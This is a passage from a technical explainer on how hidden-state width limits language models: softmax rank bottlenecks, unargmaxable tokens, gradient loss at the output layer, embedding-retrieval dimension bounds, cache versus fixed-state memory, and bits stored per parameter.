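| The seawater is too | ¼ | ½ | ¼ | 0 | 1 |

With a width of 1, the hidden state is a single number h. The last two entries in each row must be h times the same two numbers, so one row's pair must be a multiple of the other's. Since (0, 1) is not a multiple of (1, 0), the model can match only one of the two contexts. With a width of 2 it can match both, and V − 1 dimensions are always enough for V tokens.

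Once training has fixed the unembeddings, some single distributions are out of reach too. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) gives "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" as an example, and credits Chang and McCallum with the general result. If the four unembeddings form a parallelogram, "king" plus "woman" equals "queen" plus "man". The logits then add up in the same way, so

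$$P(\text{king}) \times P(\text{woman}) = P(\text{queen}) \times P(\text{man})$$

Suppose only "king" and "woman" can come next in a text, and they are equally likely. The model can't give each a probability of ½, because the probabilities of "queen" and "man" would then have to multiply to ¼ while both are near zero. It can give "king" and "woman" at most ¼ each, with "queen" and "man" also at ¼. Real parallelograms are only approximate, so the limit is less strict.

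Yang and colleagues suspected that natural language has a table of very high rank, because what follows a word depends so much on context. "North", for example, often comes before "Korea" in international news but rarely in a textbook on American history. They acknowledged that this is hard to prove, since nobody knows the true probabilities.

Their remedy computes several vectors for each context, turns each into probabilities, and averages the probabilities. Averaging the vectors first would not help, because that would produce a single d-dimensional vector. On a standard test of the time, the remedy lowered a recurrent network's perplexity from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. The improvement fits their hypothesis, but averaging several predictions could also help for reasons unrelated to rank.

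### Tokens that can never rank first

If a model always picks the most probable token, only the highest logit matters. Even so, there may be a token that no hidden state can select. Suppose "hot" has the unembedding (3, 1), "salty" has (0, 3), "cold" has (0, −1) and "bland" has (1, 1). The vector for "bland" lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, so no hidden state gives "bland" a higher logit than all of them.

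| Hidden state | hot | salty | cold | bland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | −4 | −3 | 1 | −2 |

The vector for "bland" is the average of the other three, so its logit is always the average of theirs. An average can't exceed all the numbers that go into it, so no hidden state gives "bland" the single highest logit. Its probability is at most ¼.

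A token can never rank first if its unembedding lies inside the convex hull of the others. In two dimensions, the hull is the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them. If all unembeddings had the same length, none could lie inside the hull of the others, and each token would rank first when the hidden state pointed in the direction of its unembedding.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) explain the same limit through rankings in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*. Four tokens can be ranked in 24 orders, but with a width of 2 and no added offsets, only 12 can occur. Which 12 depends on the unembeddings. In the example above, the missing orders include all six with "bland" on top.

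Grivas and colleagues looked for such tokens in real models by trying to find, for each token, a hidden state that gives it the highest logit. They started with the token's own unembedding. If another token got a higher logit, they reflected the vector across the boundary where the two logits are equal, and repeated this up to 2,500 times. For the few tokens where this search failed, they used a slower method that either finds a suitable vector or proves that none exists.

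A search of seven language models, including GPT-2 and BERT, found that every token could score highest for some hidden state. The search needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. Of 143 translation models, 13 had tokens that could not score highest for any hidden state. All 13 came from one group of 32 models with a width of 512. Another group had no such tokens, even though some of its models had a width of only 256, so width alone doesn't determine whether these tokens occur. Nearly all of the 427 affected tokens were rare fragments, such as strings of odd characters. Only two were word stems, and the models could use other tokens instead.

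With 10,000 random unembeddings, tokens that can never rank first should disappear once the width exceeds about 30. Today's language models are more than a hundred times as wide, so such tokens are unlikely to be a practical problem.

### Every token on a circle

Two dimensions are enough for any token to rank first, for any vocabulary size. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove this by placing the V unembeddings at different points on a circle of radius 1. If the hidden state points in the same direction as a token's unembedding, that token has the highest logit, because the other unembeddings have the same length but point in different directions. When the hidden state is very short, all tokens have a probability close to 1/V. As it gets longer, the top token's probability rises towards 1, so each probability in between is reached at some length.

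The catch is the margin, the gap between the highest logit and the next. If the tokens are evenly spaced and the hidden state has length |h|, the margin is

$$|h|\left(1 - \cos\frac{2\pi}{V}\right) \approx |h|\,\frac{2\pi^2}{V^2}$$

| Tokens on the circle | Margin, as a fraction of the hidden state's length |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.002 |
| 50,257 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 128,256 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |

With Llama 3's vocabulary, a hidden state would need a length of about 4.4 billion to give one token 99% of the probability. Even 32-bit numbers are too coarse for this. Just below 1, they are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, about 50 times the margin for a hidden state of length 1, so neighbouring tokens would get the same logit.

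Extra dimensions remove the need for such precision. Among 128,256 random directions at a width of 4,096, the largest overlap between any two is about 0.1. A hidden state that points along one of them therefore has a margin of about 0.9 times the state's length, nearly a billion times larger than on the circle.

The circle also restricts the other probabilities. If "hot" sits between "Tuesday" and "purple", one of those two is always the second most likely token when "hot" is the most likely. More dimensions loosen this restriction too. According to Godey and Artzi, Basri and Jacobs showed in 2026 that a model can match the probabilities of several of the most likely tokens even when its width is far smaller than V. The rank limit then mainly affects the many unlikely tokens, whose exact probabilities matter less.

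### How much error the rank limit causes

In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) estimated how much of a real model's error comes from the rank limit. Izzo used the Pythia models, whose training text is public, and counted how often each token came right after each of about 84,000 short contexts in that text. A model with no limits that minimised its training loss would reproduce these frequencies exactly.

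Izzo then removed every limit except rank. He gave each context and each token its own vector of 2,560 numbers, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, and adjusted all the vectors directly by gradient descent to match the frequencies. These vectors matched the frequencies far more closely than any trained Pythia model did, including the largest, with 12 billion parameters. The rank limit therefore explains little of the models' error on these contexts.

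This is good evidence that a rank of 2,560 is enough for 84,000 contexts, but three things make the test easier than real training:

- The models made about 300 billion predictions in training. Izzo leaves open whether the fit would stay good with many more contexts.
- In half of the sampled contexts, the same token nearly always came next. The circle shows that such distributions need very few dimensions.
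- Some contexts occurred only once or twice in the training text. The free vectors can memorise what followed, while a good model should spread its probability over other plausible tokens. Part of the gap between the two is therefore not a fault of the models.

Among frequent contexts, the trained models did worst where many different tokens could follow. In the largest model, the rank correlation between uncertainty about the next token and the error was 0.81. Since the free vectors did much better overall, the error more likely comes from the layers that compute the hidden state and the way training adjusts them.

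### Learning through a narrow output layer

Godey and Artzi argue that the narrow output layer does more harm in training than in use. After each prediction, training computes an error for every token, which is its predicted probability p_v minus 1 if it was the right token and minus 0 otherwise. These V errors show how each logit should change. To adjust the layers below, training combines them into d numbers:

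$$\text{gradient for the hidden state} = \sum_{v=1}^{V} (p_v - y_v)\,u_v$$

where y_v is 1 for the right token and 0 for the others. Any pattern of errors that cancels out in this sum never reaches the layers below.

In five families of models, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, the part that cancels out had 95% to 99% of the length of the full list of errors. The remaining part is perpendicular to it, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the full list, which means the remaining part still has 14% to 31% of the original length. Projecting a vector from 128,256 dimensions onto a random 4,096-dimensional subspace would keep about 18% of its length, so the loss is roughly what the sizes of d and V would predict.

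The d numbers are the exact gradient for the hidden state, so the lost part is not a calculation error. It describes changes to the logits that no change in the hidden state could produce. The remaining question is whether training would be faster if more of it were kept.

To test this, Godey and Artzi trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters each on 11 billion tokens. All had the same layers and a width of 4,096, but each had a different limit on the rank of its output matrix, from 32 to 4,096. Fixing the width separates the effect of the output layer from the reduced interference that greater width brings. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks for six of the models.

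| Output rank | Average score |
|---|---|
| 32 | 42.0% |
| 64 | 45.2% |
| 128 | 46.3% |
| 256 | 49.1% |
| 1,024 | 50.4% |
| 4,096 | 50.8% |

The model with rank 4,096 reached the same loss after 700 million tokens that the model with rank 32 reached after 11 billion, a 16-fold difference in training speed. But no current language model has an output rank near 32, and most of the improvement in scores came below rank 256. The experiment also can't show that gradients are the cause, because a low rank restricts both which probabilities a model can produce and what it can learn from its errors.

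The researchers tried to separate the two in a second experiment. They used an artificial language in which each text is one symbol repeated to the end, so the model only had to copy. The circle shows that two dimensions are enough for this, and the model had 576. It learned the language well with small vocabularies but had more trouble as V grew. With 131,072 symbols, it didn't learn the language properly at any learning rate the researchers tried.

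The rank limit can't be the reason here, but lost gradients or too few examples of each symbol could be. The amount of training text was the same for every vocabulary, so the model saw about 625 texts per symbol with the smallest vocabulary and only five with the largest. A better test would keep the number of texts per symbol fixed. But the model failed even when it used one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. It could then copy a rare symbol by passing its embedding through, so the lack of examples should matter less.

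*Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026), a later study by the same researchers, added a second output that points at an earlier position in the text and copies the token there. This gives the errors another route to the layers below. Models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters reached the ordinary models' final loss 1.25 to 2 times faster. They also got better at predicting tokens they didn't copy, as expected if the lower layers were learning more from each error. However, about 60% of tokens in the training text had already appeared in the same context, so copying directly would help even without a gradient problem.

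### The same geometry in document search

Many search systems work like the last step of a language model. An embedding model turns each document and each query into a vector, and the system returns the k documents whose vectors have the highest dot products with the query vector. The query vector corresponds to the final hidden state, and the document vectors to the unembeddings. Picking the highest-scoring next token is the case k = 1.

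Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, built a test called LIMIT to show that a single vector can't select every combination of documents. Each of its 50,000 documents lists what a made-up person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing. Each query has exactly two correct documents, and together these answers cover nearly all possible pairs of 46 documents.

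Leading embedding models with up to 4,096 dimensions struggled to get even 20% of the right documents into their top 100. They also did poorly on a small version with only the 46 documents:

| Method | Right documents in the top 2 | Right documents in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 4.3% | 21.7% |
| E5-Mistral, cut to 32 dimensions | 7.9% | 32.6% |
| E5-Mistral, 4,096 dimensions | 29.5% | 68.1% |
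| GTE-ModernColBERT, several vectors per document | 83.5% | 97.6% |
| BM25, which matches words | 97.8% | 100% |

The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when it could read the 46 documents directly. BM25 relies on matching exact words. Replacing the items in the documents with synonyms lowered its score by 89%, compared with 39% for the embedding model Qwen3.

These results show that current embedding models fail at a simple task. Their vectors have enough dimensions for it, but the models don't learn to compute the right vectors for new queries. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly instead of computing them from text, 12 dimensions were enough for the small version. When they trained an embedding model on the test queries themselves, it put 98.4% of the right documents in the top ten out of all 50,000, with only 32 dimensions. Training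 on similar queries about other things gave at most 2.8%, even with 1,024 dimensions.

### Any k documents with 2k + 1 dimensions

The first version of the paper based its theory on the sign rank of a table that has a plus sign where a document is relevant to a query and a minus sign where it is not. The sign rank is the smallest number of dimensions in which dot products can reproduce all the signs. If the table contains a query for every possible set of k documents, one might expect its sign rank to grow with the number of documents, n.

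It does not. Alon, Frankl and Rödl showed in 1985 that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for any n. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, explain the construction:

1. Give each document a different number t, and use (1, t, t², ..., t^(2k)) as its vector.
2. Use the coefficients of a polynomial as the query vector. The dot product is then the polynomial's value at t.
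3. Choose a polynomial that is positive at the k right documents and negative at all others. It has to change sign at most twice around each right document, so 2k sign changes are enough, and a polynomial of degree 2k can have that many.

To select only document 3 from a numbered list, for example, we can use

$$-(t - 2.5)(t - 3.5) = -8.75 + 6t - t^2$$

The query vector is (−8.75, 6, −1), and document 3 has the vector (1, 3, 9). Their dot product is −8.75 + 18 − 9 = 0.25. Documents 2 and 4 each score −0.75, and all others score lower. With five dimensions, the same method can select any two documents out of a billion. If only the ranking matters, the constant first coordinate is unnecessary, so selecting k documents takes 2k dimensions, or two for a single document, as on the circle.

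Like the circle, the construction replaces dimensions with precision. If all vectors have length 1, the guaranteed margin is only about

$$\frac{1}{(2n)^{2k}\,(2k)^{1/4}}$$

For pairs among 50,000 documents, this is about 7 × 10⁻²¹. The slightest rounding or change in a document's wording would change the results.

### How the required margin changes the answer

Weller and colleagues therefore replaced their theorem with one that requires a margin. All vectors have length 1, and every right document must score at least 2γ above every wrong one:

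1. Take two different sets of k documents. One document, i, is only in the first set, and another, j, is only in the second.
2. The query for the first set scores i above j by at least 2γ, and the query for the second set scores j above i by at least 2γ. The two query vectors must then be at least 2γ apart.
3. Balls of radius γ around all the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes gives

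$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d \ge \frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

With γ = 0.1, selecting any pair out of 50,000 documents takes at least 9 dimensions, selecting any 100 out of a million takes at least 425, and selecting any 1,000 out of a million takes at least 3,296. Weller and colleagues point out that the largest of these figures exceed the number of dimensions large search systems use, and that real models would need more.

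But for large k, no number of dimensions can provide a margin of 0.1. Bangachev and colleagues prove that the largest possible margin is about

$$\gamma_{\max} \approx \frac{1}{2\sqrt{k}}$$

A query has to separate the average vector of its k documents from the average of the rest, and for a typical set these averages are at most about 1/√k apart. The largest possible margin is half that distance, or about 0.05 for k = 100 and 0.016 for k = 1,000. The figures of 425 and 3,296 dimensions are correct lower limits, but no vectors can meet the requirement used to calculate them. With a margin of 0.016, the same formula gives about 1,900 dimensions for selecting any 1,000 out of a million documents.

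Bangachev and colleagues also settle how many dimensions the largest possible margin takes, up to a constant factor. The number is of order

$$k \ln \frac{n}{k}$$

For a fixed k, the required dimension grows only with the logarithm of the number of documents, which helps explain why embeddings with about 1,000 dimensions work for searching billions of documents.

This is the same order as for basis pursuit and less than the roughly k² needed to read k active features with dot products. A query can be any vector, not just a sum of feature vectors, so it can compensate for the overlaps between documents.

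The two groups also disagree about what training can achieve. Weller and colleagues adjusted vectors directly to select every pair of documents, using InfoNCE, a training loss that compares the right documents with all the others. The number of documents they could handle grew roughly with the cube of d, and they extrapolated to limits of 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sigmoid loss, which scores each query-document combination separately. They needed close to five dimensions, the theoretical minimum for selecting pairs, almost regardless of the number of documents. The extrapolated limits therefore reflect the choice of loss rather than the geometry.

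Neither experiment shows what an embedding model can learn from text, because in both the vectors could take any value. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) measures this more directly by fitting formulas that predict search performance from the number of dimensions and the size of the model. It cites Weller and colleagues' theorem as a sign of a built-in ceiling on what dot products can retrieve. For small k, that ceiling is too high to explain the failures on LIMIT. It matters more when a query must be able to select any set of 1,000 documents, because that requires at least 1,900 dimensions even with the largest possible margin.

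## One vector, the whole context and the weights

Claims about how much a language model can hold may refer to any of three stores. A hidden state contains intermediate results for one token at one layer. The cache contains vectors from every earlier token of the current text. The weights contain what the model learned in training and stay the same from one text to the next. The limits in the earlier sections apply to the hidden state, which is by far the smallest of the three.

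### Three stores in one model

A head sets its attention weights by comparing the current position's query with the key of each earlier position. It then adds up the shorter vectors, called values. Later tokens can't change a token's keys and values, so software computes them once and keeps them in the key-value cache.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with eight key-value heads, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. A configuration table in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) shows that each key or value has 128 numbers. Every token therefore adds 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 65,536 numbers to the cache, sixteen times the model's width.

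| Store | Numbers | Bits, at 16 per number |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| Cache for 10,000 tokens | 655 million | 10.5 billion |
| Weights | 8.03 billion | 128 billion |

At 10,000 tokens, the cache is 160,000 times the size of one hidden state. It becomes as large as the weights at about 122,500 tokens, just below the model's maximum of 131,072.

These are nominal sizes. The model computes the cache from the text, and 170,000 bits are enough to specify any 10,000 tokens, so the cache can't contain more information about the text than that. Most of its 10.5 billion bits hold the same text in a form that attention can search. But even 170,000 bits are 2.6 times what a single hidden state could hold if all its bits were usable.

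### Why one vector does not cap the context

If a prompt lists 500 people with their phone numbers and then asks for John Powell's, the model can answer without storing the whole list in any single vector. The hidden state at the end of the question only has to identify whose number to look for. An attention head's query then matches the keys at John Powell's entry, and the values there supply the first digits. After writing those digits, the model computes a new hidden state and uses it to retrieve the next ones.

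The model computes a new vector for every token and can use the whole cache each time, so it does not have to fit everything into 768 numbers, which was the concern in the first section. Even if two long prompts end in the same final hidden state, their caches can differ, so the continuations can diverge one token later.

Vector width limits what the model can use in a single step. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 32 attention heads each retrieve 128 numbers and add their results to the same 4,096-dimensional stream, which has plenty of room for one phone number. Calculating something that depends on all 500 phone numbers, such as their sum, is harder, but the model can write down partial sums, which then become part of the cache.

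### Models with a fixed store

Instead of a growing cache, recurrent networks and state-space models have only their fixed-size state, which they update at each token. In linear attention, a related design, the state of each head is a matrix S. In the simplest version, the model adds the product of each token's key k_i and value v_i to this matrix, and reads it with a query q:

$$S = \sum_i k_i v_i^\top, \qquad S^\top q = \sum_i (k_i \cdot q)\, v_i$$

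If the query equals one key and is orthogonal to all the others, the result is exactly that key's value. If another key has a dot product of 0.6 with the query, the result also contains 0.6 times that key's value. Features in a hidden state interfere in the same way. At most 128 keys can be orthogonal if they have 128 dimensions, but a text may have thousands of tokens. Newer versions gradually shrink old entries or correct them when writing new ones.

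An early comparison with transformers came from Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*. They proved a limit on copying for any model with a state of B bits. Each state leads to one output, so the model can copy at most 2^B different strings correctly. For random strings of n tokens from a vocabulary of V, its error rate is therefore at least

$$1 - \frac{2^B}{V^n}$$

They also constructed a two-layer transformer that copies by lookup. It takes the last few tokens it has written, finds the same sequence in the input, and outputs the token that follows it. This fails only if a sequence of that length occurs twice. In a random string of 1,000 letters, the probability that any six-letter sequence repeats is below 0.4%. The width this transformer needs grows only with the logarithm of the string's length, because the cache stores the string.

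Jelassi and colleagues then trained transformers and Mamba, a state-space model, with about 160 million parameters each. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. When the training strings had at most 50 letters, Mamba failed on strings only slightly longer. The transformers' accuracy fell more slowly as strings grew, and one way of encoding position kept it nearly perfect up to 1,000 letters. Position encoding therefore seems to explain part of the copying failures discussed earlier.

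In another task, the model had to produce the tokens that follow a given sequence in a text. Mamba did poorly on long texts when the sequence came after the text, but perfectly when it came before. When the sequence comes first, the model can ignore everything that doesn't match it, so it needs very little memory. The comparison is a good control because the task is otherwise the same.

The researchers also compared pretrained Pythia and Mamba language models on the phone-book task. Once the book had at least 70 entries, the smallest Pythia (410 million parameters) did better than the largest Mamba (2.8 billion), although Mamba was slightly better at predicting ordinary text. The theorem can't explain the gap on the phone-book task, because the larger Mamba models had enough bits in their states to store the whole context, as Jelassi and colleagues note.

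The later paper *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) trained linear-attention models directly on recall. The number of pairs the models retrieved correctly grew roughly in proportion to the size of the state, while adding parameters at a fixed state size made little difference. Ordinary language-model training did not reliably produce the same ability. State size therefore limits recall, but a model can fall well short of that limit if it isn't trained for recall.

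Many current open models combine the two designs. *PrefixChain* (2026) lists Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3 among them. Kimi K3 has three fixed-state layers for every attention layer, plus a final attention layer, according to SGLang, which makes software for running models. That makes 69 fixed-state layers and 24 attention layers. In the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, the fixed state has 12.6 million numbers and the cache grows by 16,384 numbers per token, according to *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026). The cache becomes larger than the fixed state after 768 tokens, and at 10,000 tokens it is 13 times as large.

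In these hybrids, exact recall seems to depend on the attention layers. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model reads a context, then answers a question after either the cache or the fixed state has been reset. The study concludes that the model cannot retrieve particular items from the fixed state. This may be because attention already provides recall, so there is little need for the fixed state to develop it during training.

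### How fast the store must grow

Copying random strings is an extreme task, since ordinary text rarely requires a model to remember every token. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, asked how much it does require. They split a text of n tokens into two halves, X and Y, and estimated the mutual information between them:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

H(Y) is the number of bits needed to specify the second half on its own, and H(Y | X) is the number needed by a reader who already has the first half. If these are 6,000 and 5,600 bits, the mutual information is 400 bits.

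The researchers used Llama 3.1 405B's predictions to estimate both terms for Wikipedia and books from before 1919. The mutual information grew as a power of the text's length, n^β, over thousands of tokens. Earlier estimates of β range from about 0.5 to 0.95, so doubling a text's length would raise the mutual information by 41% to 93%.

When a model predicts the second half of a text, it can use the first half only through its store and the most recent token. The store therefore needs at least as many bits as the mutual information between the halves, so it must grow at least as fast as n^β. A transformer's cache grows in proportion to n, which is always enough. A state of fixed size eventually becomes too small, unless one uses larger models for longer texts.

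Chen and colleagues tested this on 4,096-token passages from books. GPT-2 and Mamba models of about 130 million parameters did equally well at the start of a passage, but GPT-2 did better towards the end. A GPT-2 with 355 million parameters did worse than a Mamba with 790 million at the start but had caught up by the later positions.

The pattern fits the theory, but the theory doesn't predict it would appear at this length. In GPT-2's vocabulary, 64,000 bits can specify any text of 4,096 tokens, and 4,000 16-bit numbers could hold those bits. Mamba's states are much larger than that, so they aren't too small by the theorem's standard. As with the phone book, a more likely reason is that the models use their states inefficiently. Chen and colleagues also point out that meeting the condition doesn't make a model good, and that a large Mamba can still take less computation to run than a small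 transformer.

### What the weights hold

A model can also answer questions about facts that aren't in its prompt, and that knowledge must come from its weights. To measure how much knowledge the weights hold, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of up to 10 million invented people. They drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender at random, so no model can infer these attributes from anything else. Together, the attributes contain 47.6 bits per person.

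They calculated how much a model had stored from the probabilities it gave to the right answers. A birth city, for example, is one of 200, so storing it takes 7.6 bits. A model that gives the right city a probability of ½ still lacks one bit, so it has stored 6.6 bits. The facts about a million people, including their names, total about 55 million bits.

GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored at least 2 bits per parameter at their peak and never more than 2.3, whatever their depth and width. A narrow, deep model therefore held about as much as a wide, shallow one with the same number of parameters. Several other changes did affect the amount:

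- **Repetition.** The figure of 2 bits needs about 1,000 exposures to each fact. With 100 exposures, it fell to 1 bit.
- **Precision.** Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits had almost no effect, but rounding them to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.
- **Junk text.** When seven-eighths of the training text was useless, models stored a twentieth as much of the useful part, at 100 exposures per fact. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two.

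*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information models can store by training them on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 and so contained 704 bits. The researchers calculated how many fewer bits were needed to specify the strings with the trained model than without it, and added more strings until this total stopped rising. Models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. One with 6.86 million parameters held 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. Training at 32-bit precision instead of 16-bit raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

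The two studies count different things. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts in a text, and they checked that models could use them to answer questions. The weights must also encode how the biographies are worded, but this doesn't count towards the total. Morris and colleagues count every token, and their models only have to predict the strings as written. They also trained for much longer: with a set of 36,000 strings, their procedure shows the model each string more than 50,000 times.

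At these rates, the 8 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 8B would hold 16 to 29 billion bits, or 12% to 23% of their nominal size. Both figures are extrapolations from much smaller models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) instead estimates the parameter counts of closed models from how many facts they recall.

### The smallest width for a given number of facts

If the number of parameters determines how many facts fit, width might matter only because wider models have more parameters. In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) tested width directly by searching, for each number of facts N, for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn all N without error within 40,000 passes through the data. The facts have the form "Paris, capital of, France", but with random contents. They use three relations, and every entity is a single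 token with its own embedding.

| Facts N | Smallest width d | Share of parameters in the embedding table | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 25% | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 68% | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 92% | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 99% | 2.18 |

The widths are averages over three runs. They fit a logarithm:

$$d \approx 2.756 \ln(N + 80.6) - 10.09$$

Doubling a large number of facts therefore adds only about two coordinates. A power law, with d proportional to N^0.259, fitted significantly worse, but only when the researchers included more than 6,240 facts. For a billion facts, the logarithm predicts a width of 47 and the power law about 300. Both are well below the smallest GPT-2's width of 768, although these estimates extrapolate far beyond the data.

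Basareh and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that language models may have much more room for knowledge than earlier estimates suggest, because the embedding table grows with the number of facts. With 49,920 facts, the table has 16,643 rows and holds 99% of all parameters. If we count every parameter, as Basareh and colleagues also do, the model stores about 2.2 bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's result.

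A constant number of bits per parameter also explains why the width grows logarithmically with the number of facts. Identifying one of 16,640 entities takes 14 bits, so an entity's three facts, which each identify one entity, take 42 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the entity's row in the table needs a width of about 21, and the measured width was 19. More facts mean more rows, but each row gets longer only because it takes more bits to tell the entities apart.

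The researchers also kept the number of facts at 9,216 while replacing entities with relations, which shrinks the embedding table. The last column follows from their widths and the model sizes.

| Entities | Relations | Smallest width d | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,216 | 1 | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| 3,072 | 3 | 15.3 | 2.1 |
| 576 | 16 | 38.0 | 2.1 |
| 144 | 64 | 46.3 | 1.8 |
| 96 | 96 | 45.0 | 1.8 |

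Storing the same number of facts can require nearly eight times the width, while the bits stored per parameter hardly change. When the table is small, the rest of the model has to store the facts, and a one-layer model can only add parameters outside the table by becoming wider.

Adding layers is the other way to get more parameters. At a width of 8, a one-layer model could learn 730 facts and a 16-layer model could learn 4,850. As Basareh and colleagues note, this growth is slower than linear, but it is close to the roughly 700 and 5,200 facts that a constant 2 bits per parameter would give.

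The constant depends on the design. A model based on the newer OLMo-3 learned 6,240 facts at a width of 6, compared with 14.3 for the GPT-2 design. A width of 6 works out to about 2.7 bits per parameter with separate embedding and unembedding tables, or 5.3 with one shared table. The measured widths also depend on careful training. When the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the smallest width grew roughly as N^0.75 instead of logarithmically.

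*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* proves that a width of order R log N is enough for N subjects with R relations each. In the construction, each subject's embedding has R blocks, one for each answer, and the feed-forward step picks the block for the relation in the question. The total number of parameters is similar to that of designs that store facts in the layers. The researchers also found evidence of a similar mechanism in trained models. When they froze the feed-forward step and gave the subjects suitable embeddings for new facts, the model answered correctly without retraining.

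Real models can't rely on the embedding table this way. Llama 3.1 8B has a fixed vocabulary, and its embedding and unembedding tables together contain only 13% of its parameters. Most people and places have no token of their own, so the layers must store most facts about them. Basareh and colleagues did not test how the smallest width grows with N when the table has a fixed size. Real facts also have patterns that random ones lack. When relations were symmetric, as with siblings, the models needed less width for the same number of facts.

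The evidence therefore suggests that the number of parameters is the main limit on how many single facts a model can store. Kimi K3 should be able to store far more of them than GPT-3, even though its hidden states are narrower.

Width matters more when a model has to combine facts without writing down intermediate answers. "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" needs two facts in sequence. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* shows that a narrow model can answer such questions directly if its feed-forward steps have on the order of N × R neurons, enough to look up every fact. Otherwise, the subject's vector has to contain the answers to every possible chain of questions. With ten relations and chains of three, that is 1,000 answers. If the model can write down the wife's name first, it can look up each fact separately and needs close to the same width as for single facts.
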